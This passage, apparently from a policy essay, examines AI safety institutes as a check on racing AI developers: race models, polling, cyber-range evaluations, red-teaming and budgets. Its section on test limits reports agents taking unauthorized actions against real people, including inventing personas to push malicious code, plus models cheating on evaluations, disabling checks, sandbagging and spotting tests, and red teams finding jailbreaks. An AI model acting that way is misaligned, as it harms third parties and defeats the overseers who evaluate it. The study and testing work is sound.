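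Newer models suggest that competition does not always lead firms to race. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two firms that can speed up, slow down or pause at any time while safety research advances at a steady rate. When the more capable firm gets ahead of safety research, both firms risk a disaster that would permanently end their profits. The firms race if this risk is low, but slow down out of self-interest, without government involvement, if it is high. At intermediate levels of risk, either behavior can persist, depending on what each firm expects the other to do.

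To see what "low" means here, suppose the two firms are level, their profits would grow by 10% a year if both raced, and safety research moves at half the speed of an all-out race. Keeping pace with safety research would cut profit growth to 5% a year. Racing is therefore the rational choice for both firms as long as the added risk of disaster is below about 5% a year, even though it is horrifying for everyone else.

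In this model, secrecy makes pacing harder to sustain, because a firm that can hide its progress until it deploys an AI model can build a larger lead before its rival reacts. Information has the opposite effect from the one in the 2013 model, because firms can use it to see that a rival has slowed down, and can then slow down too. An institute that could look inside companies would help sustain pacing even if it couldn't forbid anything.

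*Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026), a companion paper by the same economists, opens with an exchange at Davos in January 2026. Demis Hassabis, who led Google DeepMind at the time, took a question about whether he would support a pause that all his rivals joined. "I think so," he said. Amodei agreed, but said that an enforceable agreement was very hard to get. The paper found that two firms stop at a definite point if they observe each other perfectly and know each other to be rational. When news of a stop travels too slowly, they may never stop. When trust is low, they always race until disaster strikes. Faster detection isn't always better, because at middling levels of trust it can tempt each firm to wait for the other to stop first.

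Theorists disagree about how strong the underlying incentive to race is. In *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025), rivals race however large the shared catastrophe would be, because they lose so much by coming second. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) rejects the usual view of the race as a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does best by racing whatever the other does. It argues that racing isn't in a developer's own interest, because people overestimate the prize and racing makes opponents more likely to race.

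I would be a mistake to treat this as a quarrel about game theory only.

If developers face a prisoner's dilemma, an institute needs the power to enforce a minimum standard, because each developer gains by breaking its promises. If each developer would stop as long as the others did, trustworthy information might be enough.

AI companies' conduct in 2026 doesn't fit the bleakest models, such as the 2013 model, in which a company that is cautious in this way loses the race. In September OpenAI shelved the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra because the model fell short of the company's standards in alignment tests, Reuters reported. That month it also paused training and evaluation of its most capable models to work on safety and security, at "a real competitive cost", according to OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*. Anthropic then delayed the first stage of training for its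 next model by at least six weeks. Its shares rose 15.9% on the day of the announcement, according to WSOC-TV's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*.

The Anthropic case is less impressive on closer inspection. As the personal newsletter Tech Trenches complained in *Same Song, New Ticker*, nobody outside the company saw the original training date or can check the new one. Index funds also had to buy the shares that day, so the price is weak evidence of what investors thought of the delay. Meanwhile, the evaluator METR had estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier, so its progress could still be accelerating despite a six-week delay.

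Both companies also want their rivals to have to do the same. On 30 November 2026 Altman and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, proposed evolving limits on how far AI may exceed human intelligence. Before passing each threshold, anyone developing AI would have to prove that their safeguards were adequate. Altman and Brockman complained that OpenAI was making serious safety decisions without knowing whether other developers followed comparable standards. This is more or less the problem the race model describes.

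Company leaders could try to agree on a minimum safety standard among themselves, but competitors who agree to slow down may run into antitrust law. The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development* reported that Amodei has said some useful forms of coordination are legally difficult and need government support. Altman thinks companies can start without an antitrust exemption. A public body that set the minimum would avoid much of this legal difficulty.

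It would still need something to measure. OpenAI favours *perplexity*, a measure of how well a model predicts the next piece of text, alongside other evaluations. Jakub Pachocki, its chief scientist, argues in OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence* that major new abilities have appeared as perplexity improved. On 4 December Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief scientist, replied with counterexamples, which the Chinese technology site IT之家 reported in *Anthropic 回应 OpenAI“AI 限速”倡议*. OpenAI's GPT-4o and o3 had almost the same prediction error, 0.904 and 0.902, but scored 127 and 149 on a broad index of capability. GPT-4.5 had a lower error, 0.876, but scored only 137. A limit based on prediction error would therefore have caught GPT-4.5 before the more capable o3.

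Kaplan also warned that developers could game the measure, and that it would push them towards more reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for completing tasks and can teach it to pursue the reward itself. He would rather combine several checks, including direct tests of whether a model can evade monitoring. The two companies agree that there should be a shared standard but disagree about what it should measure, which is a good reason to have someone other than the competitors choose.

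Other company leaders reject the diagnosis. In July 2026 Jensen Huang, head of the chipmaker Nvidia, argued that open models give American developers and cybersecurity defenders more tools. Four days later Mark Zuckerberg, head of Meta, presented widely available "personal superintelligence" as protection against a future controlled by a handful of companies and governments. Axios described their shared fear as control by a small group of gatekeepers. On this view, a stronger institute could become another gatekeeper or help the existing ones.

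Huang and Zuckerberg have commercial reasons for saying this, as Amodei and Altman have for asking for rules. Nvidia, for example, benefits when many developers buy chips. But the objection doesn't depend on their motives. OpenAI, Google and Anthropic already have the lawyers, security teams and government contacts to complete a complex certification process, while start-ups would struggle, as Axios' *Behind the Curtain* pointed out. The race model can't settle the matter. Disaster is the only bad outcome in it that doesn't depend on who wins, so it can't represent a safe AI that makes its owner far too powerful.

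A minimum that applied only to the most capable models would spare most small developers, but not one that was about to reach the frontier or wanted to publish the weights of a very capable model. The two fears conflict here, because publishing weights spreads power but also makes any later safeguard impossible to enforce. How far an institute should go depends partly on which danger is worse, and nobody has a good way to measure that.

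### Who bears the risk

Economists call a cost that falls on people outside a transaction an *externality*. If a customer uses a model to build a biological weapon, most of the victims will have had no dealings with either the customer or the developer. A pandemic could cost far more than everything the developer owns, which is the most it can lose. In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, a disaster costs the firms only their future profits, so a 5% annual risk can look acceptable to them. Liability law is meant to make companies bear the costs they impose on others, but it can't make a bankrupt company pay, and it can't compensate the dead. Amodei himself has argued that liability alone won't ensure safety.

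The size of the risk remains a matter of judgement. Paul Christiano, the head of safety at the American institute from 2024 to 2026, said in lectures in late 2026 that building AI as quickly and easily as possible would carry a roughly even chance of an AI takeover. He thought an AI accident was the most likely cause of death for most people in the room. He also said that any such figure was somebody's subjective opinion, with no quantitative model behind it. The argument doesn't depend on a figure that high, because even a 1% chance of killing a large part of humanity would be an enormous risk to impose on people who hadn't agreed to it.

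However, people outside the companies also stand to benefit from AI. Amodei, whose father died of a disease that became curable a few years later, believes AI could cure most major diseases within five to ten years. Somebody with such a disease might reasonably want the companies to hurry, and a delay would harm that person without their consent too. So going slower isn't always better for the public, and an institute that considered only dangers would judge the right speed poorly. It could still keep a company from deciding the speed for everyone by releasing a model.

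It is also not quite true that the public has no say. Americans elect the Congress that has so far passed no major law on frontier AI, and they elected a president who opposes binding rules. On a strict view, those who want rules have had their say and lost. This is too strict, I think, to be convincing:

 elections turn on many issues at once, and voters have had little chance to choose between policies on advanced AI. Even in the midterm elections of November 2026, Wiblin ranked AI only about fourth or fifth among the causes of the backlash against the governing party.

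Opinion polls are more direct evidence. Wiblin reports that four in five Americans, including almost 80% of Republicans, want the government to keep AI safety rules even if they slow development. He names no pollster, but the figures match a spring 2025 Gallup survey for the Special Competitive Studies Project, a technology and national security think tank. Gallup asked about rules for "AI safety and data security" together, so some of those who agreed may have been thinking mainly of data security. Wiblin also says, again without naming the pollster, that 67% of Americans think AI is advancing too quickly and 2% too slowly.

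Other survey figures deserve less trust. In 2024 the Center for AI Policy cited a survey by Mark Webster, an expert in search-engine optimization, in which 79% of Americans wanted strict AI regulation. The result is close to Gallup's but does little to confirm it, because wanting "strict regulation" is different from wanting to "keep safety rules."

The better polls are good evidence that most Americans would like more caution, and that this isn't a partisan view. They can't show how much people would give up for it. Someone who tells a pollster that AI should slow down may feel differently if that means waiting an extra year for a cancer drug. Support for safety rules also doesn't settle whether the rules should come from an AI safety institute, an ordinary regulator or a court. The polls also cover only Americans. Most of the people who would suffer in a global disaster vote in neither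 the United States nor Britain, so a stronger institute in Washington or London wouldn't answer to them either.

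## What an institute can learn by testing a model

An institute can hold developers to a common minimum of safety only if it can tell which models fall below that minimum. Legal powers would do little without good tests, because an institute that stopped a release would have to explain why. The fourth premise of the argument for a counterweight therefore depends first on how much outsiders can learn about a model by testing it. So far, outsiders have been able to show quite convincingly that a model can do something dangerous, but they have much more trouble showing that it can't.

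### How an evaluation works

Testers first choose a particular harm, because "Is this model safe?" is too vague to test. They might ask instead whether the model could break into a company's network on its own. By the end of 2025 the AI Security Institute had studied more than 30 frontier systems. Its main subjects included cyberattacks, chemistry and biology.

They then build tasks that stand in for the harm. Many cyber tasks are *capture-the-flag* problems, in which a model has to find a hidden string of characters by, say, exploiting a flaw in a program. AISI has a set of 96 short cyber tasks, which it grades by the experience a human would need, from a general technical background up to ten years or more in cybersecurity. A *cyber range* is a longer test, set in a simulated network, where the model has to string many steps together. AISI's range The Last Ones has about 20 machines and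 32 steps, and would take a human expert roughly 20 hours, according to AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*

A language model only produces text. To let it act, testers connect it to a *scaffold*, a program that repeatedly runs the commands the model writes and returns the results, until the model solves the task or runs out of budget. The budget is usually a number of *tokens*, the short pieces of text that models read and write. AISI found that raising the usual budget changed how hard a task the models could solve and how fast the most advanced models seemed to be improving.

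Models respond differently each time, so testers run each task repeatedly. In April 2026, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to complete The Last Ones, succeeding in three of ten attempts, according to the AI Security Institute. With only one attempt, testers would probably have recorded a failure.

Scoring is easy when a program can check whether the model found the right flag. On a range, testers also count steps, so they can tell a model that stalled early from one that nearly finished. Mythos Preview averaged 22 of the 32 steps. An expert or another AI model has to mark written answers. Testers may also read the *transcript*. AISI's *Assuring agent safety evaluations by analysing transcripts* describes this as a log of the instructions, the model's reasoning, its use of tools and what the tools returned.

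A score means little until there is something to compare it with. One comparison is with the time a human expert would need, although the AI Security Institute calls this inexact, since models fail at some tasks that people do quickly and breeze through others that people find hard. Another is with earlier models. For this the American institute uses a statistical method from school examinations, which CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) sets out. Each model has a capability, θ, and each task a difficulty, δ. The chance that the model solves the task is:

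p = 1 / (1 + e^−(θ − δ))

A model whose capability equals a task's difficulty has a 50% chance of solving it. On CAISI's capability scale, an extra 400 points multiplies the odds of success by ten, so a model 400 points better would have about a 91% chance on the same task. The method can rank models that took different sets of tests, much as an exam board can compare pupils who sat different papers. But it reduces a model's abilities to one number, which is why CAISI calculates a separate figure for cyber ability.

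Finally, testers report how uncertain they are. Three successes in ten attempts are compatible with a true success rate anywhere from about 7% to 65%. More attempts would narrow the range, but they take time and money. The range accounts only for chance, not for mistakes in the task or the possibility that the model would have done better with a better scaffold.

Inspect, AISI's free software, handles much of this routine. A tester supplies a set of problems, a *solver* (the instructions and scaffold the model uses to work on them) and a *scorer*. Inspect then runs the model and records the transcript. It can also keep the model in a *sandbox*, a sealed-off computing environment where it can run commands without reaching other systems. Testers can repeat the same test on a different model. AISI released Inspect in April 2024 and has since added ready-made evaluations and tools for reading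 transcripts. In June 2026 AISI also published a playbook to guide other organizations in "building their own AISI".

CAISI used Inspect's standard agent to test GLM-5.2 and also rebuilt an outside cyber test in Inspect. Shared software makes British and American results easier to compare, but a flaw in Inspect could mislead both institutes in the same way.

### Zero Energy

AISI published the results of Zero Energy, its hardest cyber range, on 1 December 2026. It built the simulated company network with SpecterOps, an American security firm, and Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) helped review the network's security, according to Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026). Unlike AISI's earlier ranges, Zero Energy had no planted way in, and the NCSC's review found no complete route to the target, according to Diario TI's *GPT-6.2 Astra supera la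 prueba de ciberataque más difícil del Reino Unido*.

The network had separate zones for the company's offices, its system managers and its researchers, with software on the machines to detect attacks. Each model started on a computer connected to this network, without a login or internet access. AISI told each model to recover the scrambled password of the main administrator in the research zone, which would give it control of the Windows machines there, but gave it no hints.

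| Model | Successful runs | Median time | Median cost |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 completed | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | None | – | – |

Mathur reports in *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* that an unrelated technical fault cut short a twelfth run of GPT-6 Astra. Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours* notes that the five-hour solution was GPT-6.2 Astra's fastest run, which took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50. The typical run took three times as long, but its cost of $168 is still very low for a break-in of this kind. After twelve successes in twelve runs, a true success rate below about 78% would be surprising, though the model may not always succeed.

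AISI had predicted that no model released in 2026 would finish the range. "It was solved the first time we used it," the institute wrote, in a passage quoted by The Jakarta Post. The models also worked in a way AISI had not seen on its earlier ranges. They "formed hypotheses, designed experiments to test them" and built or repaired their own tools, according to AISI's technical report, quoted by Help Net Security.

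The conditions favoured the attacker in several ways. AISI ran the test without safeguards or human defenders, and it had switched off a Windows feature that protects passwords because the feature didn't work well in the simulation. The software lacked security updates from September 2026 onwards, and the network was small, with no cloud services or real employees. Most importantly, a badly configured router let the models reach protected internal systems from their starting computer, so they didn't have to break in from outside. AISI will correct this in the next version, which will test models starting both outside and inside the network.

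AISI nevertheless called the result "a floor, not a ceiling". A better scaffold, a larger budget or a human guiding the model could have improved it, and the new behaviour made AISI suspect that the models could do more than it had measured. The claim is sound for similar conditions but less convincing for real attacks, because the router fault made the test easier than AISI had intended and nobody knows whether the models would have succeeded without it.

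Peter Haigh, the NCSC's deputy chief technology officer, thought it possible, and "perhaps likely", that the newest models could break into some British companies' networks on their own. But he did not think AISI had shown that AI could reliably defeat any well-protected organization, or evade a capable security team. He added that the simulated network may have been more secure than many real ones, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities*.

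GPT-6 Astra did less well in tests by Irregular, a private security firm, than AISI's results alone might lead a reader to expect. Irregular had the model attack real software and hardware. It succeeded on 63% of the easy challenges, 39% of the hard ones and none in the top category, "Elite", according to Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*.

AISI ran a pre-release version of GPT-6.2 Astra on the range from 10 to 13 November, and OpenAI released the model in the middle of the month. A few days were enough to discover a major new ability, which is encouraging for a possible counterweight. It is worrying, however, that the test became too easy so soon. The range had taken five months to build, and every model AISI reported on before GPT-6 Astra had failed it, but the next two passed every time. Those two still differ in run time and cost, but AISI can't use the pass rate to measure how much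 further the next model has advanced, so it will need a harder range.

### Other ways to test

AISI's comparison of open-weight and closed models avoids some of these problems, because a task that is unrealistically easy is easy for both kinds of model. The institute gave each model five attempts at 70 of its short cyber tasks and ten runs on The Last Ones. For each open-weight model, it then looked for the earlier closed model that had done about equally well.

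On the short tasks, GLM-5.2, from the Chinese company Z.ai, matched Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic had released four months earlier. On the range, it got only as far as Claude Opus 4.5, which was almost seven months older. These two comparisons produced the estimate of a four-to-seven-month gap. DeepSeek V4-Pro was five months behind on the short tasks, but on the range it did worse than a closed model that was seven months older and had not been at the frontier. However, a full run on the range cost about $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro, compared with $46 for GLM-5.2 and $85 for either Claude model.

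AISI treats the evidence from ranges as weaker because it has few of them, and because a model may stall either on a particular step it can't do or by losing track of a long task. The gap could also widen again. The estimate compares the open models with closed ones from before April 2026, so it leaves out the unusually large advances of Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 that month. A later joint test by the British and American institutes suggests that this omission matters. According to NIST, the Chinese model Kimi K3 reached step 17 of The Last Ones on average, while the most capable American models reached step 28.5.

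AISI tested models' effect on people in three persuasion experiments, which Hackenburg and colleagues reported in *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, published in *Science* in December 2025. The experiments covered 19 models and 707 political issues, with nearly 77,000 participants. The researchers compared the opinions of people who had talked to a model with those of people who hadn't. Training a model specifically to persuade made it up to 51% more persuasive, and telling it how to argue made it up to 27% more so. Using a larger model or tailoring messages to the individual made less difference. The techniques that made models more persuasive also tended to make them less accurate.

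A control group lets researchers say that the conversation caused the change of opinion, which is stronger evidence that a model can persuade people than a high score on a quiz about rhetoric. A change of opinion doesn't show that anyone would vote differently. The result also raises a problem for pre-deployment testing, because someone could train a model to persuade after it had passed its tests.

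CAISI's assessment of GLM-5.2 is closer to a general examination. Z.ai published the model's weights on 16 June 2026, so CAISI could download them and test the model on its own servers without asking the company. CAISI first reproduced two of Z.ai's published scores to check that it had set up the model properly. The table gives five of GLM-5.2's results, as percentages with standard errors, beside the best score from an American model in the assessment.

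| Test | What the model has to do | GLM-5.2 | Best American score |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| ExploitBench | Build attacks on flaws in the Chrome browser's code | 21.4 ± 0.9 | 57.2 ± 1.1 (Mythos Preview) |
| CTF-Archive | Solve difficult capture-the-flag problems | 39.3 ± 2.9 | 70.5 ± 2.7 (GPT-5.5) |
| PortBench | Rewrite a program in another programming language | 41.7 ± 4.5 | 80.1 ± 2.5 (Mythos Preview) |
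| GPQA Diamond | Answer graduate-level science questions | 91.4 ± 2.0 | 95.5 ± 1.5 (GPT-5.5) |
| SMT 2025 | Solve advanced school mathematics problems | 97.8 ± 1.3 | 98.7 ± 0.7 (GPT-5.5) |

An institute with its own tests can find weaknesses that it would miss by only repeating published ones. On PortBench, CAISI's own private test, CAISI found GLM-5.2 significantly weaker at coding than Claude Opus 4.6, although Z.ai had placed it between the newer Opus 4.7 and 4.8. GLM-5.2 would look almost level with the best American models on the science and mathematics tests alone, but those tests are now too easy to separate good models, and their questions are public, so a model may have seen them in training.

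CAISI judged the model to be similar in overall ability to GPT-5.2, which was about six months older, and similar in cyber ability to Opus 4.6. The cyber result matches what AISI found on its short tasks. The two institutes mostly used different tasks, so their agreement is fairly good evidence that the result doesn't depend on one set of questions.

### Testing safeguards and repairing them

Testers also need to know how hard it is for an ordinary user to get past a model's safeguards. Governments call the staff who play the attacker a *red team*. AISI's red team, led by Xander Davies, needed about six hours to get past the safeguards of the newest ChatGPT at the time and obtain hacking tips, according to a New York Times article that Malaysia's The Star carried in May 2026. The team also got an AI system to supply a recipe for making a lethal mixture at home. The Times agreed not to name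 that system for safety reasons.

A *universal jailbreak* works across many harmful requests, which makes it much more useful to an attacker than a jailbreak that may fail on the next question. In February 2026 AISI described an automated way to generate universal jailbreaks against the best-defended systems, and criminals could automate the search too.

The red team gives its findings to the company, which tries to fix the problem and reports back. OpenAI repaired a dozen or more weaknesses in GPT-5 this way before its release. For its later models, OpenAI has kept jailbreaks from earlier testing and tries them again on new versions, so that old weaknesses don't return. GPT-6 Astra refused 91.5% of the requests in OpenAI's own cyber jailbreak tests, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol, according to OpenAI's *Path to Astra*. This is a large improvement, but about one request in twelve still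 got through, and an attacker can try more than once.

CAISI's results for GLM-5.2 show that a model's safeguards can seem good when a tester asks in one way and fail when the tester asks in another. The model refused most of 30 openly malicious cyber requests, even when CAISI used a public jailbreak. But it refused none of ten longer tasks that required it to build a working attack without a stated malicious purpose.

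A company can't make such repairs to copies of an open-weight model like GLM-5.2, and users can remove its refusals. One alternative is to remove dangerous material from the training data so that the model never learns it. AISI tested this on open-weight protein models in October 2026 and found that it worked, but that further training might undo the effect.

### What tests cannot show

A failed attempt is weak evidence that a model lacks an ability. A model with a one-in-four chance of completing a range will still fail ten times in a row about 6% of the time, and an attacker who pays $168 per attempt can afford many more than ten. The testers may also have used a poor scaffold or too small a budget. And the model may change. AISI says that after it reported on Mythos Preview in April 2026, it received a newer version of the model, which became the first to complete both ranges AISI was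 then using.

This limits the powers that an institute could sensibly use. A test that reveals a dangerous ability can justify stopping a model's release, but no test result is enough by itself to certify that a model is safe. Developers would need other evidence too if the law required them to prove that their models were safe, as Altman and Brockman's proposal would above certain thresholds. AISI has worked on *safety cases*, which are structured arguments that a system is safe in a particular setting. It has published a template for arguing that a model lacks dangerous cyber abilities, though someone still has to judge whether the argument is sound.

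Tests can also miss what a model will do in circumstances the testers didn't think of. AISI learned this from an accident in July 2026, when it ran a cyber challenge 122 times across seven models, with internet access on and the developers' filters against cyberattacks off. In ten of those runs, agents took unauthorized action against real people and organizations, according to AISI's *Incident Report*. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of the 19 actions AISI counted, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two.

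In the worst incident, an agent tried to put malicious code into a real open-source project. It invented several people and used their accounts to press the project's maintainer to accept the code, but the maintainer refused. AISI had no system monitoring the test as it ran, so it noticed only when its general security monitoring picked up unusual traffic. It found no evidence of real harm, but admitted that in several cases harm had been only narrowly avoided.

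The accident is hard to interpret. In some runs AISI had set up the task wrongly, so the agent treated going beyond the rules as the only way to succeed. In others the agent had everything it needed and still broke the rules. AISI couldn't be certain when the agent had identified the people it was dealing with as real and when it had treated the situation as an exercise. AISI has since tightened its control of internet access and begun live monitoring. It also built a test based on the accident, which it had not anticipated. In September 2026 AISI reported that GPT-6 Astra carried out similar attacks in simulations more often than earlier OpenAI models had.

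If a model can recognize a test, its behaviour there may be a poor guide to its behaviour elsewhere. In April 2026 AISI put an AI agent in a sandbox and took some steps to hide where it was. The agent still identified AISI by name and worked out who one of its human operators was. A model could in principle also do badly on purpose, which researchers call *sandbagging*. AISI has tested ten ways of detecting this on models that researchers had set up to sandbag. That is a sensible way to check a detector, but a model that sandbagged without being told to might do it differently.

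Cheating can make a model look better than it is. AISI defines cheating as breaking the rules or leaving the scope of a task to reach the goal by a shortcut. No model in its study was told to cheat, but all of them tried. Claude Mythos Preview tried in 7.8% of its runs and GPT-5.4 in 14.1% (67 of 475), with the others in between, according to The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat*. More capable models didn't consistently cheat more, which suggests that a developer's training methods strongly affect how often its models cheat.

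In one case, AISI had accidentally made a task impossible. The model wrote a program, ran it on an outside service and used it to try to get into AISI's testing systems. AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* explains that asking models about such behaviour afterwards was not much help. They described what they had done as wrong less than half the time, and their written reasoning often didn't mention it.

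The American institute uses a definition that is more about the measurement than the rules. For Hamin and Edelman, writing for CAISI, a model cheats when it exploits a gap between what a task is meant to measure and how the testers built it. They searched old transcripts and found that cheating had produced at least 4.8% of the results on one cyber test, but only 0.1% to 0.3% on two others. (These are successful cheats on 2025 and older models, so they can't be compared directly with AISI's figures for attempts.)

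In one example from CAISI, OpenAI's GPT-4o had to use a particular software flaw to make a server stop responding, but instead flooded the server with random data until it stopped. In another, OpenAI's o4-mini had to fix a bug that made a check in a program fail, but disabled the check instead. The scoring program recorded a success in both cases. An institute that relied on the score alone would have credited the models with skills they hadn't shown.

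Some of this is easy to prevent. CAISI now runs its coding tests without internet access and limits its cyber tests to approved sites. It has also rewritten vague instructions and now tells models that disabling a server by some other method will count as a failure. CAISI's *Practices for detecting and preventing evaluation cheating* recommends that AI models search the transcripts and that people check what they find. The models that search do better when they are given the intended solution, but on a range like Zero Energy, which had no planted solution, they would have to search without one.

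Daws (2026) reported in *AISI outlines priorities to tackle frontier AI evaluation gaps* that AISI published guidance in October 2026 on gaps in how companies train and evaluate frontier models. AISI described the guidance as a view of the practices that developers most urgently need, and said it would work with industry and others to develop them. Some of those practices evidently don't exist yet, so an institute that had to enforce good testing would still be working out what good testing is.

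AISI's staff currently review transcripts by hand for every capability result the institute publishes, and to the best of their knowledge, none of those results includes successful cheating. But GPT-6.2 Astra's median run on Zero Energy used 73 million tokens. Even if the model was mostly rereading earlier text, a dozen such runs produce far more material than a small team can read closely. AISI warns that faster releases could leave outside testers too little time for this checking. If a developer rushed a release, its model would count as tested even though the institute couldn't fully trust the result.

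## Money, staff and computing power

An institute's *capacity* is the amount of testing it can finish properly between receiving a model and the model's release. It depends on money, computers, skilled people and time. An institute that only advises ministers can test the most interesting models and skip the others, but one that serves as a counterweight to company leaders has to check every developer, because otherwise there is no common minimum of safety.

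### Annual budgets and longer pledges

AISI says it receives £66 million each financial year and has more than 100 technical staff. It employs about 200 people in total, including policy and operations staff, according to its June 2026 job advertisement *Director AISI*. CAISI receives $10 million a year, about an eighth as much, according to the Associated Press' *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety Are Reporting* (2026).

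Governments often announce totals for several years, which makes budgets easy to exaggerate. In June 2025 British ministers promised AISI £240 million, Civil Service World's *Spending Review* reported. This was part of a £2 billion package for AI that runs from 2026–27 to 2029–30, according to Highways Magazine. Over those four years, the £240 million comes to £60 million a year, so it is probably much the same money as the annual £66 million.

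The chancellor, John Healey, promised AISI a further £120 million in autumn 2026. HM Treasury's *Chancellor unveils Britain’s ambitious plan for AI* (2026) calls this money "additional" but doesn't specify the period it covers. If AISI received it evenly over the last three years of the £2 billion package, its annual funding would rise to just over £100 million.

In the United States, Congress gave the centre $10 million in fiscal 2026, as in each of the previous two years, according to FedScoop's *CAISI would benefit from more resources, OSTP director tells lawmakers*. That amount is a maximum, since the congressional statement quoted by Federal Budget IQ allows "up to" $10 million for the centre, alongside at least $55 million for NIST's AI research. A government technology fund has also lent the centre $10 million over two years. Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* counts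 half of this loan and puts the centre's 2026 funding at about $15 million, while AISI still has almost six times as much.

The Trump administration has asked Congress to raise the centre's funding from $11 million to $28 million in fiscal 2027, according to *NIST Budget Update* (Gates and Szakal, 2026). The same request would cut total funding for NIST's laboratory programmes from $843.9 million to $729.2 million. Congress makes the final decision, and in November the Associated Press still reported the centre's allocation as $10 million.

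The table's figures for the other institutes are older, and most are setup costs. They come from the Centre for Future Generations' *The global AI safety institute network, explained*, which found no clear figures for Japan or France in 2024.

| Body | Amount | What it covers |
| --- | --- | --- |
| AISI | £66 million | One financial year |
| AISI | £240 million | Probably four years, 2026–27 to 2029–30 |
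| AISI | £120 million | Extra money promised in 2026, period not stated |
| CAISSI | $10 million | One fiscal year |
| EU AI Office | €46.5 million | Setting up the office, with money moved from existing budgets |
| Canadian AI Safety Institute | C$50 million | Five years from 2024, or C$10 million a year |
| Singapore's Digital Trust Centre | S$50 million | Setting up the centre in 2022, before it became an institute |

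### Testing is cheaper than training

The developers have far more money than AISI. Training a model on an industrial scale can cost tens or hundreds of millions of dollars, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *A National AI Laboratory to Support the Administration’s AI Agenda*. At the upper end, a single model would cost more than AISI spends in a year. According to HM Treasury, OpenAI and Anthropic have offered a new British laboratory for AI and biosecurity up to £200 million in credits for using their models. That is about three times AISI's annual budget, although the credits presumably cost the companies less than their face value.

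But this comparison makes the institutes look weaker than they are, because they don't have to build the models they test. The Federation of American Scientists estimates that computing for a serious evaluation programme costs millions of dollars a year. Individual tests can be very cheap. At the median cost of $168 per run, AISI's twelve runs of GPT-6.2 Astra on Zero Energy would have cost about $2,000. Building the range took five months of skilled work, which must have cost much more.

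However, testing is becoming more expensive because models can now make good use of very large token budgets. In July 2026 the AI Security Institute's *More compute, more capability* reported that, with 2.5 million tokens per task, the best models had an 80% chance of completing cyber tasks that take a person about two hours. With 50 million, this rose to about 14 hours. About 8% of AISI's short cyber tasks were solved only when a model could use 10 million tokens or more, and no model finished The Last Ones with fewer than 30 million. An institute that limits tokens to save money may therefore conclude that a dangerous model is harmless.

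Models also need more tokens for longer tasks. The AI Security Institute (AISI) estimates that an AI agent needs millions of tokens for a job that takes a person an hour, and billions for a week's work. At the price of the Zero Energy runs, roughly $2.30 per million tokens, a billion tokens would cost $2,300. Running a hundred billion-token tasks ten times each would cost $2.3 million per model. AISI could afford this for several models a year, but testing just one would use almost a quarter of CAISI's budget. Falling prices will help, and AISI is trying to predict the results of expensive runs from cheaper ones.

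AISI also has priority access to more than £1.5 billion worth of public computing. This isn't part of its budget, and other researchers use the same machines. The machines are most useful for AISI's own research and for work on open-weight models, since developers normally don't share the weights of their closed models.

### Hiring people who could earn more elsewhere

Staffing is the tighter limit on the institutes. New PhDs who join AI companies often earn twice the pay cap for most US federal employees, and senior researchers earn at least five times the cap, according to the Federation of American Scientists. Some also own shares in private AI companies, which makes it harder for a government to employ them.

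Michael Kratsios, the White House's science and technology director, told Congress in July 2026 that the centre needed to recruit talented people for "tours of duty", FedScoop reported. The idea is that a specialist might accept lower pay for a year or two but not for a career. This makes recruitment easier, but the institute has to replace its testers regularly and loses the knowledge they haven't written down.

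Britain let AISI fill some posts without open competition, the normal route into civil service jobs. Open competition can be slow, and the people AISI wanted were used to starting work within a week of applying. AISI took this problem to the Civil Service Commission, which regulates civil service recruitment, in 2024, according to the Commission's *Supporting urgent and specialist recruitment to meet a government priority* (2026). The Commission can legally exempt some appointments from open competition, and it gave AISI "Class Approvals" for a small number of posts of a defined kind. AISI had to give candidates technical and behavioural interviews and report on how it used the approvals. The Commission was satisfied, and it raised the limit and offered the same arrangement to other organizations.

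The AI Security Institute (AISI) says it can hire technical staff of almost any nationality and sponsor their visas, although its other staff have to meet the usual civil service rules. In 2025 it advertised a research post outside the government's standard pay framework for digital specialists. The Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT) also brings in outside experts through an exchange programme, according to its annual report (DSIT, 2026).

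These methods seem to have worked. AISI's chief technology officer, Jade Leung, led a team at OpenAI. Geoffrey Irving, its chief scientist, and Chris Summerfield, its research director, have between them led teams at OpenAI, Google DeepMind and the University of Oxford. AISI still pays less than the private sector, as Cavanaugh and Camilleri note. (Hiring from the companies also creates conflicts of interest.)

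According to the Federation of American Scientists, many senior researchers in industry can't choose their subjects or publish much, and some have moved to universities for far lower salaries to get that freedom back. A government institute also pays less than industry, but it can offer the same freedom, along with early access to models, which no university has. CAISSI's silence since the summer of 2026 therefore hurts recruitment, because an institute that stops publishing gives up one of its few attractions besides pay.

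More money doesn't produce more experts straight away. The British Budget that increased AISI's funding also included £40 million for a National Agentic Security Unit to investigate AI agents that go rogue, according to Professional Security's *Budget comments* (2026). The new unit, the biosecurity laboratory and AISI will probably compete for some of the same experts.

### What the American centre lost in 2026

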